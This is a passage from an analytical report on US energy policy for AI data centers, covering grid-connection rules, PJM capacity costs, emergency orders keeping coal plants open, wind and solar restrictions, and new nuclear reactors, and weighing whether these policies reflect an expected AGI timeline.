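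Even a one-year delay would matter to an official who expected AGI in 2028. Portsmouth's first phase would open in 2028 with less power than the computers at Colossus 2, a data center on private land, could already draw in late 2026. Most of Portsmouth's capacity would come later. If the leases were meant to help an American company build AGI first, they would probably contribute very little.

An official working to that deadline could have favored AI developers with chips and power equipment on order, but the department chose an investment firm, a government contractor and a company that had been building solar farms until 2025. It did not name an AI company as a tenant when it announced the Paducah project, and OpenAI signed its Portsmouth lease five months after the groundbreaking. OpenAI plans to use some of that capacity for frontier training, but SB Energy got the site for other reasons.

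Someone who expected AGI soon could still want a campus that opened in 2031, because companies would need many chips to run AGI after building it, and because AGI might arrive a few years later than forecast. These reasons support having more computing power in general, but they do not explain why the first data centers had to open by 2027.

The delay is weaker evidence about what officials believed in April 2025. They could have meant the 2027 date seriously and then run into cleanup rules and a turbine shortage, or they could have kept the date because it was already in Biden's order. Neither the request for information nor the later announcements of developers mention AGI.

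The department has been more explicit about its other reasons. *Powering America's AI Future*, a department web page on data centers, argues that the country leading the AI race controls technological progress, economic development and military power. Wright credited federal land, in the same sentence in both the Portsmouth and Paducah announcements, with adding power plants, creating jobs and helping the United States win the AI race. A campus that opens in 2031 could still do all three.

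## Grid connections and who pays for them

A data center on federal land usually needs the grid as much as one on private land does. The federal government influences grid connections mainly through the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission. In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to consider national rules for large loads. In June 2026 FERC instead ordered six regional grid operators to defend or change their own rules, and they filed proposals in November. By then, rising electricity bills had caused a political backlash against data centers, and much of the argument was about who should pay for connecting them.

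### From request to power

A developer first asks the local utility for a certain amount of power at a certain site. The utility, often with the regional grid operator, models the grid with the new load added and works out which lines and substations it would overload. The developer and the utility then agree on who will pay for upgrades, and the utility builds them. Before switching the site on, the utility checks that the equipment works safely with the grid.

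The upgrades usually take longest, since a new high-voltage line can take four to eight years. Projects that nobody will build also slow down the study stage. In Texas, connection requests reached about 474 GW in 2026, more than five times the state grid's record peak demand, according to Utility Dive. Charging for studies can discourage weak projects. American Electric Power's Ohio utility began charging $10,000 to $100,000 for a study and reported that its forecast of large loads fell from 30 GW to 13 GW.

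Utilities also worry that running data centers will suddenly disconnect from the grid. On July 22, 2026, a fault on one line in northern Virginia led data centers drawing about 3.8 GW to disconnect. PJM, the region's grid operator, restored the balance between supply and demand within nine minutes. It is now considering whether to require data centers to stay connected through such faults, as Texas regulators decided to do in July.

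Developers generally pay for equipment that serves only their site. It is harder to decide who should pay for upgrades to the shared network, or who should cover the cost if a data center closes early or never opens. By March 2026, utilities in 36 states had proposed or adopted 77 sets of special terms for large customers. From January 2027, Dominion in Virginia will require customers above 25 MW to sign 14-year contracts. These customers will have to pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution capacity they reserve and 60% of the generation. A data center that reserved 100 MW and used only 40 MW would still pay for 85 MW of transmission and distribution capacity and 60 MW of generation.

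### What the Energy Secretary asked for

Wright made the proposal under section 403 of the Department of Energy Organization Act, so the decision was FERC's. FERC says the proposal covers loads above 20 MW, including factories as well as data centers. The proposal would let a customer submit a data center and a power plant as one request. Customers could get a study in 60 days if they agreed to cut their use when asked, or to run their own plant at or near the same connection, according to Enchanted Rock's *FERC Order Unlocks New Rules for AI-Driven Demand*.

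These customers can connect sooner because the grid is short of capacity for only a few hours a year. If the grid has 800 MW to spare in the worst hour, a 1 GW data center that can drop 200 MW may not have to wait for new lines. In tests organized by the research institute EPRI, data centers have cut their power use by up to 40%, Utility Dive reports. But utilities and data centers disagree about who should control the cuts. Silicon Valley Power, a California utility, insists on being able to disconnect a flexible customer itself, while data center operators fear that a sudden cut would damage their hardware.

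The proposal reopened the dispute over state authority. White & Case, a law firm, reports that the Energy Department claimed federal jurisdiction over large customers that connect directly to interstate transmission lines. FERC already regulates how power plants connect to those lines, and the department argued that large customers affect transmission and wholesale prices in a similar way. But states have long regulated factories, refineries and data centers as retail customers.

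The proposal's 20 MW threshold is about a sixtieth of the electrical power for computing at Colossus 2, so the proposal was not aimed at frontier training. However, the ban on undue discrimination would have required a broad rule anyway.

### FERC's orders of June 2026

FERC's orders told the six grid operators to justify their existing rules or propose better ones within 60 days. Their regions serve nearly two-thirds of the country's electricity demand, according to Wilson and Li (2026), in *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*. FERC (2026) raised the suggested threshold to 50 MW. It also wanted grid operators to:

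- finish most studies in 60 to 90 days, and ask for larger financial commitments as a project advances
- make large customers commit money toward the upgrades they need, even if they later use less power than planned
- offer cheaper or earlier service to customers that can limit their use of the grid
- consider studying a large load together with a new power plant nearby

A national rule would probably have taken two to five years, according to the American Action Forum's *FERC Data Center Orders Accelerate Grid Connection*. Separate orders were quicker and, in Wilson and Li's view, easier to defend if states challenged them. FERC left retail prices, the choice of retail supplier and the location of data centers to state authorities. However, the orders do not cover much of the West and Southeast, where FERC only encouraged utilities to propose their own rules.

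Consumer advocates from five states objected that the PJM order did not settle how customers would share the cost of network upgrades, as Howland (2026) reported in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*. FERC commissioner David LaCerte warned the grid operators that the commission would write the solutions itself if their answers were inadequate.

FERC later extended the deadline to mid-November. PJM then proposed to study new loads and new power plants together in a one-year review, according to Howland. If FERC approved this early in 2027, a data center that applied immediately would finish its study in 2028, and the upgrades would still have to be built. The change could help meet the demand growth that utilities expect over the coming years, but it would do little for a developer trying to train AGI by 2028.

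### Data centers beside power plants

Some developers have tried to avoid the wait by connecting a data center directly to an existing power plant, which is called co-location. The data center takes power before it reaches the grid, but may still depend on the grid when the plant breaks down, so other customers have reason to ask whether the data center is paying its share of the grid's cost.

In 2024 FERC refused to let a data center at Pennsylvania's Susquehanna nuclear plant increase its power use from 300 MW to 480 MW. PJM had not justified the special terms in the contract, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Rejects Co-Located Load Increase Proposal at Nuclear Facility* (2024).

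In December 2025, FERC ruled unanimously in a broader co-location case that PJM's terms were too unclear and inconsistent to be lawful, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*. FERC ordered PJM to add three kinds of service to the ordinary one. A customer can take interim service while it waits for upgrades, reserve a fixed amount of firm power, or reserve a fixed amount that PJM may cut when the grid is strained. For example, a 1 GW data center could reserve 300 MW from the grid and get the rest from a power plant next door. If that plant failed, the data center would have to reduce its use to 300 MW or run its own backup.

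In June 2026 FERC responded to objections to this ruling and required PJM to revise its terms further, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026). FERC also moved toward making the same services available in other regions. Clearer terms may speed up a connection, but co-location with an existing plant adds no electricity to the region, and any power the data center takes is no longer available to other customers.

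### PJM's auctions and household bills

Data centers can raise other people's bills by increasing the price of energy and the need for new lines. The best-documented effect is on the price of capacity, which is a plant owner's commitment to have the plant available when PJM needs it. PJM forecasts peak demand, adds a reserve, and buys enough capacity to cover both, usually through an auction held up to three years ahead. Every winning plant gets the same price, apart from some regional differences. When supply is short, a small increase in demand can therefore raise the cost of all the capacity, including capacity from plants built decades ago, and utilities pass that cost on to their customers.

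In July 2026, PJM bought 138,318 MW of capacity for the year starting in June 2028, at $325 per megawatt per day, or $16.4 billion in total (PJM, 2026). Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, attributed $6.3 billion of this, or 38%, to data centers, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). Over the last four auctions, it attributed $29.4 billion to data centers, or 46% of all charges.

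The earlier figures below come from Monitoring Analytics (2026) and Bloomberg's *Data Centers Added $6.5 Billion to Big US Grid’s Power Cost* (2026), and the prices come from OPIS's *PJM’s 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Clears at Price Cap for Third Time*.

| Delivery year | Price per MW-day | Cost attributed to data centers | Shortfall against PJM's reliability standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $7.3 billion | None for PJM as a whole |
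| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $6.5 billion | About 6.5 GW |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $6.3 billion | About 6.8 GW |

All three auctions reached a price cap that PJM had agreed with state governors, so the falling dollar amounts do not mean that data centers are having less effect. Without the cap, the latest auction would have cost $29.7 billion, with a price of nearly $555 across most of the region, Utility Dive reports. The cap protects customers for now, but one analyst told Utility Dive that new plants need significantly more than $325 to be worth building. The auction attracted only 525 MW of new capacity, including upgrades to existing plants.

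The monitor estimates what an auction would have cost with no data centers. Its figures therefore include older facilities unrelated to AI, as well as planned ones that may never open. If everyone in PJM's territory paid an equal share of the $6.3 billion, each person would pay about $94 a year, but businesses pay a large part of it. PJM expected the 2026/27 auction to raise some customers' bills by 1.5% to 5%, according to Energy Central's *PJM's Latest Capacity Auction*.

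Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, argue in *Full of Cold Air* that PJM's auction design and errors in its model were the main reasons bills in the region rose by about 20%. They rebuilt the model and estimated that the errors cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027.

This estimate compares actual costs with those under a better model, while the monitor's compares them with those in a region without data centers. Both can be right, and the two amounts overlap. PJM has partly accepted the criticism of its auction. According to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market* (2026), PJM concluded in May 2026 that the current design could not secure enough power because it guarantees a plant's price for only one year.

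Data centers could also lower bills if they used the grid mainly when it had spare capacity, because they would help pay for existing lines and plants. A Duke University study cited by Utility Dive found that cutting data centers' peak demand by 1% to 2% could reduce electricity rates by 0.5% to 2.8%.

PJM tried to cover its shortfall with a special purchase of about 6.8 GW. In September 2026 FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM postponed the purchase (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*). By November the amount needed could be as low as 630 MW (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*), more than 90% below the original plan, because utilities had lowered their forecasts of large loads.

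### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

On March 4, 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies promised at the White House to protect consumers from price increases caused by their data centers. The companies are to "build, bring, or buy" the power they need, which means building a plant, bringing in a supplier to provide one, or buying electricity under contract. Buying protects other customers only if the money leads to new supply. A company that buys the output of an existing plant may pay its own bill in full and still leave other customers competing for less power.

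The pledge is voluntary, so the binding obligations are in utility contracts and state rules such as Dominion's. Joseph Bowring, president of Monitoring Analytics, says companies cannot keep the promise under PJM's current rules. Data centers and households buy capacity in the same auction, so a data center that pays its whole bill still raises the price for households. Bowring wants data centers to contract for their own generation, and he wants PJM to hold a separate auction, with 15-year contracts, for those that can't.

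There is little evidence yet of how well companies are complying with the pledge. In August 2026 Microsoft cited it in a dispute over connections for its Wisconsin data centers, and said it was fully committed to paying for the infrastructure they needed. Microsoft objected that the local transmission company's terms could leave households with some of the cost and make large customers pay twice, and it opposed a fee for ending the agreement early. Wisconsin's utility regulator called the terms an improvement on past practice but wanted more work on them.

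The administration has since sought stronger protection for ratepayers. In a rare FERC filing in October, the Energy Department urged PJM to track which projects were delayed, reduced or canceled, so that the customers responsible for new generation would pay for it (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). These measures would not make any data center open sooner. Concern about electricity prices explains them better than an AGI timeline does, although officials may also have hoped that lower bills would reduce opposition to construction.

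### Opposition from states and towns

At least 81 cities and counties had paused data-center development by August 2026, according to a National League of Cities database cited by Utility Dive. Some opposition is about noise, water or land, but electricity bills have given people who live far from any data center a reason to object.

Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, used state permits to set conditions that the federal government had dropped. Under his August 2026 order, a data center above 25 MW can get a faster review if its developer pays all the grid costs it causes and brings new power from the same part of PJM's territory. A growing share of that power must be clean, reaching 32% by 2035. Developers that refuse must get all their local permits before the state will consider their applications. Shapiro also removed data centers from the state's existing fast-track program, four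 months after the first data center joined the federal fast-track list.

The November elections strengthened this opposition, since some supporters of restrictions won. A new governor or county board can change permits and zoning, and FERC's orders do not affect those powers. Credit analysts at Morningstar DBRS had warned in July that local opposition could make data-center projects riskier for lenders.

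A state can intervene late in the connection process, as Texas did. When Governor Greg Abbott ordered his audit in August, 17 large loads, most of them data centers, had passed every technical step except final approval to switch on. They were due to start operating that year and eventually draw a combined 6.6 GW. The grid operator told regulators that these loads would first have to go through some form of the audit.

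## Coal and gas power justified by AI demand

While utilities and states argued over how to connect new data centers, the Trump administration used emergency orders to keep old power plants open. By November 2026, the Energy Department had issued these orders to six coal plants and one plant that burns gas and oil, with a combined capacity of about 4.5 GW. Officials cited AI's demand for electricity, but Trump had promised to revive coal long before that demand appeared. His administration also restricted wind and solar projects that could have helped meet the demand.

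### The energy emergency and the April 2025 orders

Trump declared a national energy emergency on January 20, 2025. The White House's *Executive Order 14156* (2025) directed agencies to use any emergency powers they had to speed up energy production, including through faster wetlands permits and endangered-species reviews. The order does not mention AI or data centers; its closest reference is a warning about the energy needed "to power the next generation of technology." It gives more space to high prices and foreign threats. Trump had already pledged during the campaign to declare an emergency over energy costs, according to E&E News' *Trump ‘energy emergency’ centers on tech boom, national defense*.

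The order describes the problem as worst in the Northeast and on the West Coast, where it blames state and local policies. Texas and Virginia, two of the three states with the most proposed data-center capacity in 2026, are in neither region. The order's definition of energy covers oil, gas, coal, uranium, biofuels, geothermal heat, hydropower and critical minerals. Van Ness Feldman's *Declaring a National Energy Emergency* (2025) points out that the definition leaves out wind and solar.

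The orders of April 8, 2025, name AI. According to the White House's *Executive Order 14261* (2025), the country will need coal because of new factories and "the construction of artificial intelligence data processing centers." Section 10 of that order gave three departments 60 days to identify regions where coal plants could supply AI data centers. Most of the other sections are about the coal industry itself, including mining on federal land, steelmaking and exports.

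In its fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Reinvigorates America's Beautiful Clean Coal Industry* (2025), the White House introduced the coal order under the heading "Achieving American energy dominance." At the signing, Trump said he was ending "Joe Biden's war on beautiful, clean coal," MeriTalk reported. His press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, linked coal to dominance in both energy and AI, according to *Trump to Sign Executive Order Reinvigorating Coal Industry* (Mitchell, 2025).

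The companion order on the electric grid, the White House's *Executive Order 14262* (2025), attributes a surge in electricity demand to manufacturing and new technology, "including the expansion of artificial intelligence data centers." It directed the Energy Secretary to issue 202(c) emergency orders faster. It also directed him to identify critical power plants and keep them from closing, according to Latham & Watkins' *White House Issues Executive Order to Expand Use of Emergency Federal Power* (2025). The order led to the Energy Department's July 2025 grid report.

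### How a 202(c) order works: the Campbell plant

The Energy Secretary can use section 202(c) only in wartime or in an emergency. The causes of an emergency listed in the law include a sudden increase in demand and a shortage of electricity, fuel or power plants. In the past, 202(c) orders typically let a plant run for a few extra hours or days during a crisis such as a winter storm.

J.H. Campbell is a 1,331 MW coal plant in West Olive, Michigan. Its owner, Consumers Energy, spent several years planning to close it on May 31, 2025. State regulators and MISO, which runs the grid in 15 states, approved the plan after finding that the replacement power would be cheaper and more than make up for the lost output. The closure was part of a strategy to save customers $600 million through 2040, according to Canary Media.

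Eight days before the closing date, Energy Secretary Chris Wright declared an emergency in parts of the Midwest and ordered MISO and Consumers Energy to keep the plant available for 90 days. In his finding, quoted in the Department of Energy's *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2025), he cited a shortage of electricity, a shortage of generating facilities "and other causes." He did not cite a sudden increase in demand, which would have been the most obvious ground if AI data centers had caused the emergency.

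Wright made almost the same finding in August 2025, and the department renewed the order again in November and in February, May and August 2026. Environmental groups complained in their *Motion to Intervene and Request for Rehearing and Stay* that the February order "largely parrots" the earlier ones. The seventh order runs through February 12, 2027, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Keeps Critical, Coal-Fired Generation Operational Ahead of Winter* (2026). That is more than 20 months after the plant was due to close.

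Under these orders, MISO runs the plant in a way meant to minimize costs. Consumers Energy sells the electricity and asks FERC to let it recover any loss from customers. In 2025 the plant cost $290 million and earned $155 million, a net cost of about $605,000 a day, according to *Unpacking the Cost of 202(c) Orders*, an analysis for the Sierra Club by Wannier, Baskin and colleagues (2026). FERC has let the company charge customers in 11 states, from Montana to Kentucky, whether or not any data center near them needs the power.

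Estimates of the total differ. Wannier and colleagues calculated a net cost of more than $270 million by August 2026, while PBS News' *Federal court rejects Trump administration order keeping Michigan coal plant open* (2026) gave $259 million, based on financial filings. The company's lawyer had told the court the net cost was $43 million, Canary Media reported. The Sierra Club's estimate includes the part of the original investment that the company had not yet recovered, which may explain some of the difference. *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (Walton, 2026) reported that by November the company said it had spent more than $300 million to keep the plant open.

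Campbell did produce electricity when severe winter storms strained the grid. A department spokeswoman told the Associated Press that the plant supplied more than 650 MW, about half its capacity, every day from January 21 to February 1, 2026.

### The court ruling

Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and several environmental groups challenged the first order in court. On September 11, 2026, three D.C. Circuit judges unanimously ruled against the department in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026). They held that the department can use section 202(c) only when a power shortage threatens substantial harm and requires immediate action by the department rather than the states. They wrote that the department's broader reading would let it "pick its preferred power sources" in any state.

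The ruling leaves little room for emergency orders based on long-term forecasts of AI demand. If utilities expect data centers to need more power in 2030, states have time to approve new plants or delay closures themselves. California has delayed the closure of two gas plants with a combined capacity of 1,368 MW, slightly more than Campbell's. They were due to close in 2020 but stayed open to support the grid, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration.

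The judges vacated the first order (Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*). That order had expired more than a year earlier. The department asked the full court to rehear the case (Cedar News, 2026, *Energy Department Asks Full Court to Rehear Michigan Coal Case*). A coalition led by West Virginia supported the request, arguing that the judges had limited the department's powers "at a hard moment for the grid" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*). The department issued its seventh Campbell order while the rehearing request was pending. Separate lawsuits challenge the orders for plants in Washington State and Florida.

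### Seven plants and their cost

The department delayed the closure of six plants in 2025 and a seventh in 2026:

| Plant | Fuel | Capacity covered | First order |
|---|---|---|---|
| J.H. Campbell, Michigan | Coal | 1,331 MW | May 2025 |
| Eddystone Units 3 and 4, Pennsylvania | Gas and oil | 760 MW | May 2025 |
| Centralia Unit 2, Washington | Coal | About 700 MW | December 2025 |
| R.M. Schahfer Units 17 and 18, Indiana | Coal | 722 MW | December 2025 |
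| F.B. Culley Unit 2, Indiana | Coal | 90 MW | December 2025 |
| Craig Unit 1, Colorado | Coal | 427 MW | December 2025 |
| Stanton, one unit, Florida | Coal | About 450 MW | Mid-2026 |

The Environmental Defense Fund estimated that the orders had cost electricity customers about $593 million by November 2026, according to Planetizen's *Trump’s emergency orders to resuscitate coal plants cost ratepayers $593 million* (2026). Stanton accounted for $25.6 million of this, as Green (2026) reported in *Trump Orders to Keep Florida Coal Plant Running Cost Ratepayers Millions*. The Sierra Club put the continuing cost at about $550 million a year, or $1.5 million a day. At that rate, the total would reach about $650 million by the end of December. Both groups are suing over the orders, but the Sierra Club based its estimates for the most expensive plants largely on the owners' filings.

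Some plants were much better value than others. Campbell's net cost was about $455 a day per megawatt of capacity, while Eddystone's was only about $40, or about $30,000 a day in total. Plant owners received about $330 a day per megawatt in PJM's recent auctions. Eddystone's sales covered all its costs in January 2026, probably because of the cold weather. Centralia cost about $221,000 a day just to keep ready, and Wannier and colleagues did not believe it had run at all.

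Two of the first six plants produced no electricity in the first quarter of 2026, according to *How much electricity are 202(c) power plants producing?* (Howland, 2026). That quarter included the winter storms the department cites to defend its orders. A third plant was out of service for repairs by June.

A plant that rarely runs can still be useful as a reserve. Howland (2026) found in *DOE emergency orders are incurring additional costs. What are the benefits?* that some of the units ran when supplies were tight and may have made the grid more reliable. The department goes further, claiming that its orders "prevented blackouts and likely saved hundreds of lives." That claim depends on what grid operators would have done without the plants. Campbell's owner, for example, had already arranged replacement power.

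In *The health harms of keeping fossil fuel plants from retiring* (Kelly, Jagetia and Hauser, 2026), Environmental Defense Fund analysts used a federal model to estimate that emissions from plants operating under the orders had caused 33 to 59 premature deaths.

### Money, mining and coal use

The coal order directed the Interior and Agriculture Departments to make coal leasing the main use of federal land that contains coal, and it ended an Obama-era pause on new leases. In October 2025, a lease sale for 167 million tons of coal in Montana drew only one bid. The bid was $186,000, about a tenth of a cent per ton, and the Interior Department rejected it.

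The Energy Department said it would offer $200 billion in low-cost financing for coal investments, which could include reopening closed plants, S&P Global reported. By October 2026, nearly half of US coal plants had benefited from federal money or exemptions from pollution rules, according to a report covered in Canary Media's *How much are Trump’s pro-coal policies costing us?*.

The department claims that the administration saved more than 17 GW of coal capacity from closing in 2025. Emergency orders covered only about 3.3 GW of that. Federal loans and exemptions may have led other owners to keep plants open, but rising demand and higher power prices also gave them reason to. Some of the 17 GW would probably have stayed open under any administration.

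The orders had little effect on total coal use. Feaster (2026) calculated in *Cost of coal plant emergency orders already more than $300 million* that the coal burned under them was less than 1% of what US power plants used over the same period. Campbell burned nearly all of the coal used under the orders. In January 2026, national coal use fell by more than 6 million tons from a year earlier, although coal use in a single month depends heavily on the weather and the price of gas.

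### Gas plants for data centers

Most developers who want their own fossil-fuel plants choose gas, as at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Little of the on-site power they had announced was running by mid-2026, and a new large turbine can take several years to arrive.

Gas plants have also become more expensive. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated that they would cost about $1 billion per gigawatt. The plan for Portsmouth, Ohio, allocates $33.3 billion to 9.2 GW of gas plants, or about $3.6 billion per gigawatt. That figure is only a rough guide to prices, because the plants had no signed contracts when SB Energy described them to investors.

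Some developers use smaller machines to avoid needing a large turbine. The 620 engines approved for Stargate's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, average about 4 MW. A developer can install them in stages, but so many engines require a lot of maintenance.

The federal government has relaxed some pollution rules for gas plants that serve a data center directly, but this does not shorten the wait for a turbine. New gas power therefore poorly suits a developer who expects AGI by 2028 and has no turbines on order.

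### Whether AI demand explains the choice of plants

Keeping an existing plant open has almost no lead time, so in principle it is one of the fastest ways to supply more data centers, and someone who expected AGI in 2028 might well want to do it. But they would choose plants that could serve new data centers, and the department seems mainly to have chosen plants that were about to close.

Eddystone is the only one of the seven plants that is in one of the three states with the most proposed data-center capacity, and the only one that does not burn coal. It supplies PJM's grid, where data centers have contributed to a capacity shortage, so the argument from AI demand is strongest for Eddystone.

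The argument is also somewhat persuasive in Indiana. The Schahfer plant is in the same part of the state as the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, though a different grid operator serves that campus. But Kelly and colleagues found that one of Schahfer's two units had produced no power under the orders by the end of June 2026. Craig, in rural northwestern Colorado, is far from the main areas of data-center growth.

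Trump's support for coal is also much older than the AI boom. He campaigned on saving coal jobs in 2016. In 2017 his first Energy Secretary, Rick Perry, asked FERC to guarantee extra income for plants that kept 90 days of fuel on site, which would have helped coal and nuclear plants. FERC unanimously rejected the proposal. In 2018 the administration considered using section 202(c) to stop coal and nuclear plants from closing, citing the grid's resilience and national security.

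### Restrictions on wind and solar

On the day he declared the energy emergency, Trump also halted new offshore wind leasing and told agencies to pause approvals for wind farms on land and at sea. A federal judge struck down the pause on approvals in December 2025. In July 2025 the Interior Department began sending decisions on wind and solar projects to the Secretary's office for an extra review.

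That month Congress also cut short the tax credits for wind and solar. Projects that had not started construction by July 4, 2026, could qualify only if they were running by the end of 2027. The deadline may have increased construction for a time by giving developers a reason to hurry, but it made later projects more expensive.

The conflict with the administration's AI policy was especially clear in Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers. In December 2025 the Interior Department, citing national security, suspended work on five offshore wind farms, including a 2.6 GW project that the utility Dominion was building off the Virginia coast. A judge allowed work on Dominion's project to resume the following month.

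Wright answers that Americans need electricity "regardless of whether the wind is blowing or the sun is shining." This is a serious argument for data centers because they run day and night. Solar panels produce nothing before dawn on a cold winter morning, when demand can be near its peak, and most batteries run down within hours. The department also cites a report in which FERC and grid-reliability organizations found that the 2026 winter storms showed the need for plants that operators can turn on when required.

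Critics reply that old coal plants are unreliable too and utilities had already planned replacements. They have a good case at Campbell, where regulators had reviewed the whole mix of replacement sources, but a weaker one in PJM, which has not bought enough capacity in its auctions to meet its reliability standard.

Even if Wright is correct about reliability, his argument supports keeping some coal and gas plants, not limiting wind and solar. A wind farm doesn't make a coal plant less available on a windless night, and when the wind blows, the wind farm saves fuel and can lower prices. The department's own July 2025 count of new capacity expected by 2030 included more wind than gas.

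The administration's treatment of wind and solar is the strongest evidence that energy dominance mattered more than an AGI timeline. An official worried about running out of power before 2028 would have kept the coal plants and also built the wind and solar farms. The January and April orders do not mention AGI, and any large customer can use the power from the plants they protect. Concern about competition with other countries played some part, since the January order says that technological leadership depends on a reliable energy supply. AI demand also made the coal policy easier to defend in 2025 than in 2018, but the coal order's only section specifically on AI data centers asked three departments for a report.

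## New nuclear power and the time it takes

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power. He gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) at most 18 months to decide whether to license a new reactor, and set a goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity to 400 GW by 2050. Four small test reactors had started a chain reaction by July 4, 2026, one more than he had asked for, but none was a commercial power plant. If a developer applied in 2026 for a license to build a large reactor, it would probably not open before 2034, years after the dates AI companies predicted for AGI.

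### The four orders

Three of the four orders mention AI, and none mentions AGI. *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) covers licensing, *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (2025) covers test reactors, and *Reinvigorating the Nuclear Industrial Base* (2025) covers fuel, workers and financing. The fourth order is *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (2025).

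| Order | Main goals | How AI appears |
|---|---|---|
| NRC reform | Licensing decisions within 18 months; 400 GW by 2050 | Nuclear energy can power "energy-intensive industries such as artificial intelligence and quantum computing" |
| Reactor testing | Three test reactors with a chain reaction by July 4, 2026 | No mention of AI. Data centers are in a list of uses with desalination and hydrogen |
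| National security | A reactor at an Energy Department site by November 2027 and one at an Army-chosen base by September 30, 2028 | Reactors at department sites for "powering AI infrastructure" and other needs |
| Industrial base | Ten large reactors under construction by 2030; 5 GW from upgrades to existing plants | The country faces "a global race to dominate in artificial intelligence" |

The national-security order comes closest to being an AI policy. In it, Trump told the Energy Department to set aside at least 20 metric tons of a scarce fuel, high-assay low-enriched uranium, for private reactors that power "AI and other infrastructure" at its sites. Congress has banned Russian uranium imports from 2028, which will cut off a key source of that fuel, Utility Dive reported. Trump also told the department to begin designating AI data centers at its sites as critical defense facilities.

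Trump's stated reason was that computing at military bases and national laboratories needs power that foreign threats and grid failures cannot interrupt. This reliability argument applies to any AI the military depends on, no matter how capable it is.

### Test reactors and the July 4 deadline

The NRC normally licenses civilian reactors. Trump's testing order relied on a faster route, an exception for research. Under this exception, the Energy Department can authorize a reactor itself if it has enough control over the reactor and the reactor does not produce commercial electric power.

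In August 2025 the department chose 11 projects from 10 companies. The goal was criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself, in at least three reactors by the country's 250th birthday. Four made it, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department Continues to Deliver on President Trump’s Directive* (2026):

| Company | Reactor | Date of criticality | Location |
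|---|---|---|---|
| Antares Nuclear | Mark-0 | June 4, 2026 | Idaho National Laboratory |
| Valar Atomics | Ward 250 | June 18, 2026 | Emery County, Utah |
| Deployable Energy | Unity | June 30, 2026 | Idaho National Laboratory |
| Aalo Atomics | Critical Test Reactor | July 4, 2026 | Idaho National Laboratory |

The department counts this as exceeding Trump's goal, but the order described a pilot program outside the national laboratories, and only Valar's reactor clearly fits that description. Deployable Energy was not among the original companies and joined through a second program, the Nuclear Energy Launch Pad. Eight of the 11 original projects had not reached criticality by July 4. One of them, a reactor Oklo built in Texas, reached it about a month later, according to World Nuclear News' *US test reactors achieve milestones* (2026).

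Most of these were zero-power tests, in which a reactor sustains a chain reaction but produces so little heat that it does not need coolant flowing through it. According to New Atlas, engineers can use such tests to check their physics models, the shape of the core and the performance of the control rods. The tests do not show whether the cooling system works at full heat, how long the parts last, or what the electricity will cost.

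Aalo's test went further than some because it used a full-scale core. The company says it confirmed its supply chain, control systems and fueling procedures, according to World Nuclear News' *Criticality for fourth US microreactor to meet 4 July deadline* (2026). Aalo went from groundbreaking to criticality in less than eight months, but it had unusual help from the Idaho National Laboratory. The laboratory says startups would have needed years and hundreds of millions of dollars to assemble the buildings, safety experts and contacts with regulators it provides. A developer on an ordinary site would have to pay for much of that.

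Josh Freed of the think tank Third Way called the deadline and the goal of criticality arbitrary. In *Over before it's begun?*, Freed (2026) argued that the program diverted effort from commercial plants, since the program offered no clear path to the grid and most of the reactors were very small. The Breakthrough Journal's *From Paper to Real-Life Reactors* defended the tests as prototypes. In the past, nuclear companies often went straight from a paper design to a full-size commercial plant, where a part that doesn't fit can stop work on a multibillion-dollar project. A small prototype exposes such problems while they are cheap to fix.

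The case for prototypes is persuasive as long-term nuclear policy, but Freed's complaint about capacity still holds. Aalo's commercial reactors would produce 10 MW each, and Valar's 5 MW. A 1 GW data center would need 100 of Aalo's or 200 of Valar's, plus spares. Aalo plans to power a data center in Idaho with its next reactor in 2027. Even if it succeeds, 10 MW is less than 1% of what the computers at Colossus 2 could draw in late 2026.

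Antares also expects to produce electricity in 2027 and to put reactors on military bases in 2028, according to the Washington Examiner's *First reactor in Trump pilot program hits milestone*. These companies will generally still need NRC approval to sell power on the open market, and several planned to begin applying later in 2026.

### Faster licensing

Trump blamed the NRC for the shortage of new reactors. According to his order, between 1954 and 1978 the government authorized 133 reactors that developers later completed, but only two of those authorized since then have entered commercial operation. Licensing does not seem to have been the only obstacle, because the NRC had authorized more than two, according to the same passage. In South Carolina, for example, utilities had licenses for two large reactors but abandoned them in 2017 after spending about $9 billion.

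The new 18-month limit covers an application to build and run any type of reactor. The clock starts at the first step the rules require, and only a failure by the applicant should stop it. The limit is one year for an application to keep an existing reactor running. Trump also wanted the NRC to consider the economic and security benefits of nuclear power along with safety, and to reconsider its assumption that even very small doses of radiation do some harm.

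A financial penalty backs the limit. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, and Trump told it to cap the total. At the 2026 rate of $337 an hour, a 30,000-hour review would cost about $10 million. If the cap were $8 million, the NRC could not bill the applicant for the remaining $2 million or so. The NRC adopted fixed caps in June 2026.

It made several other changes that year:

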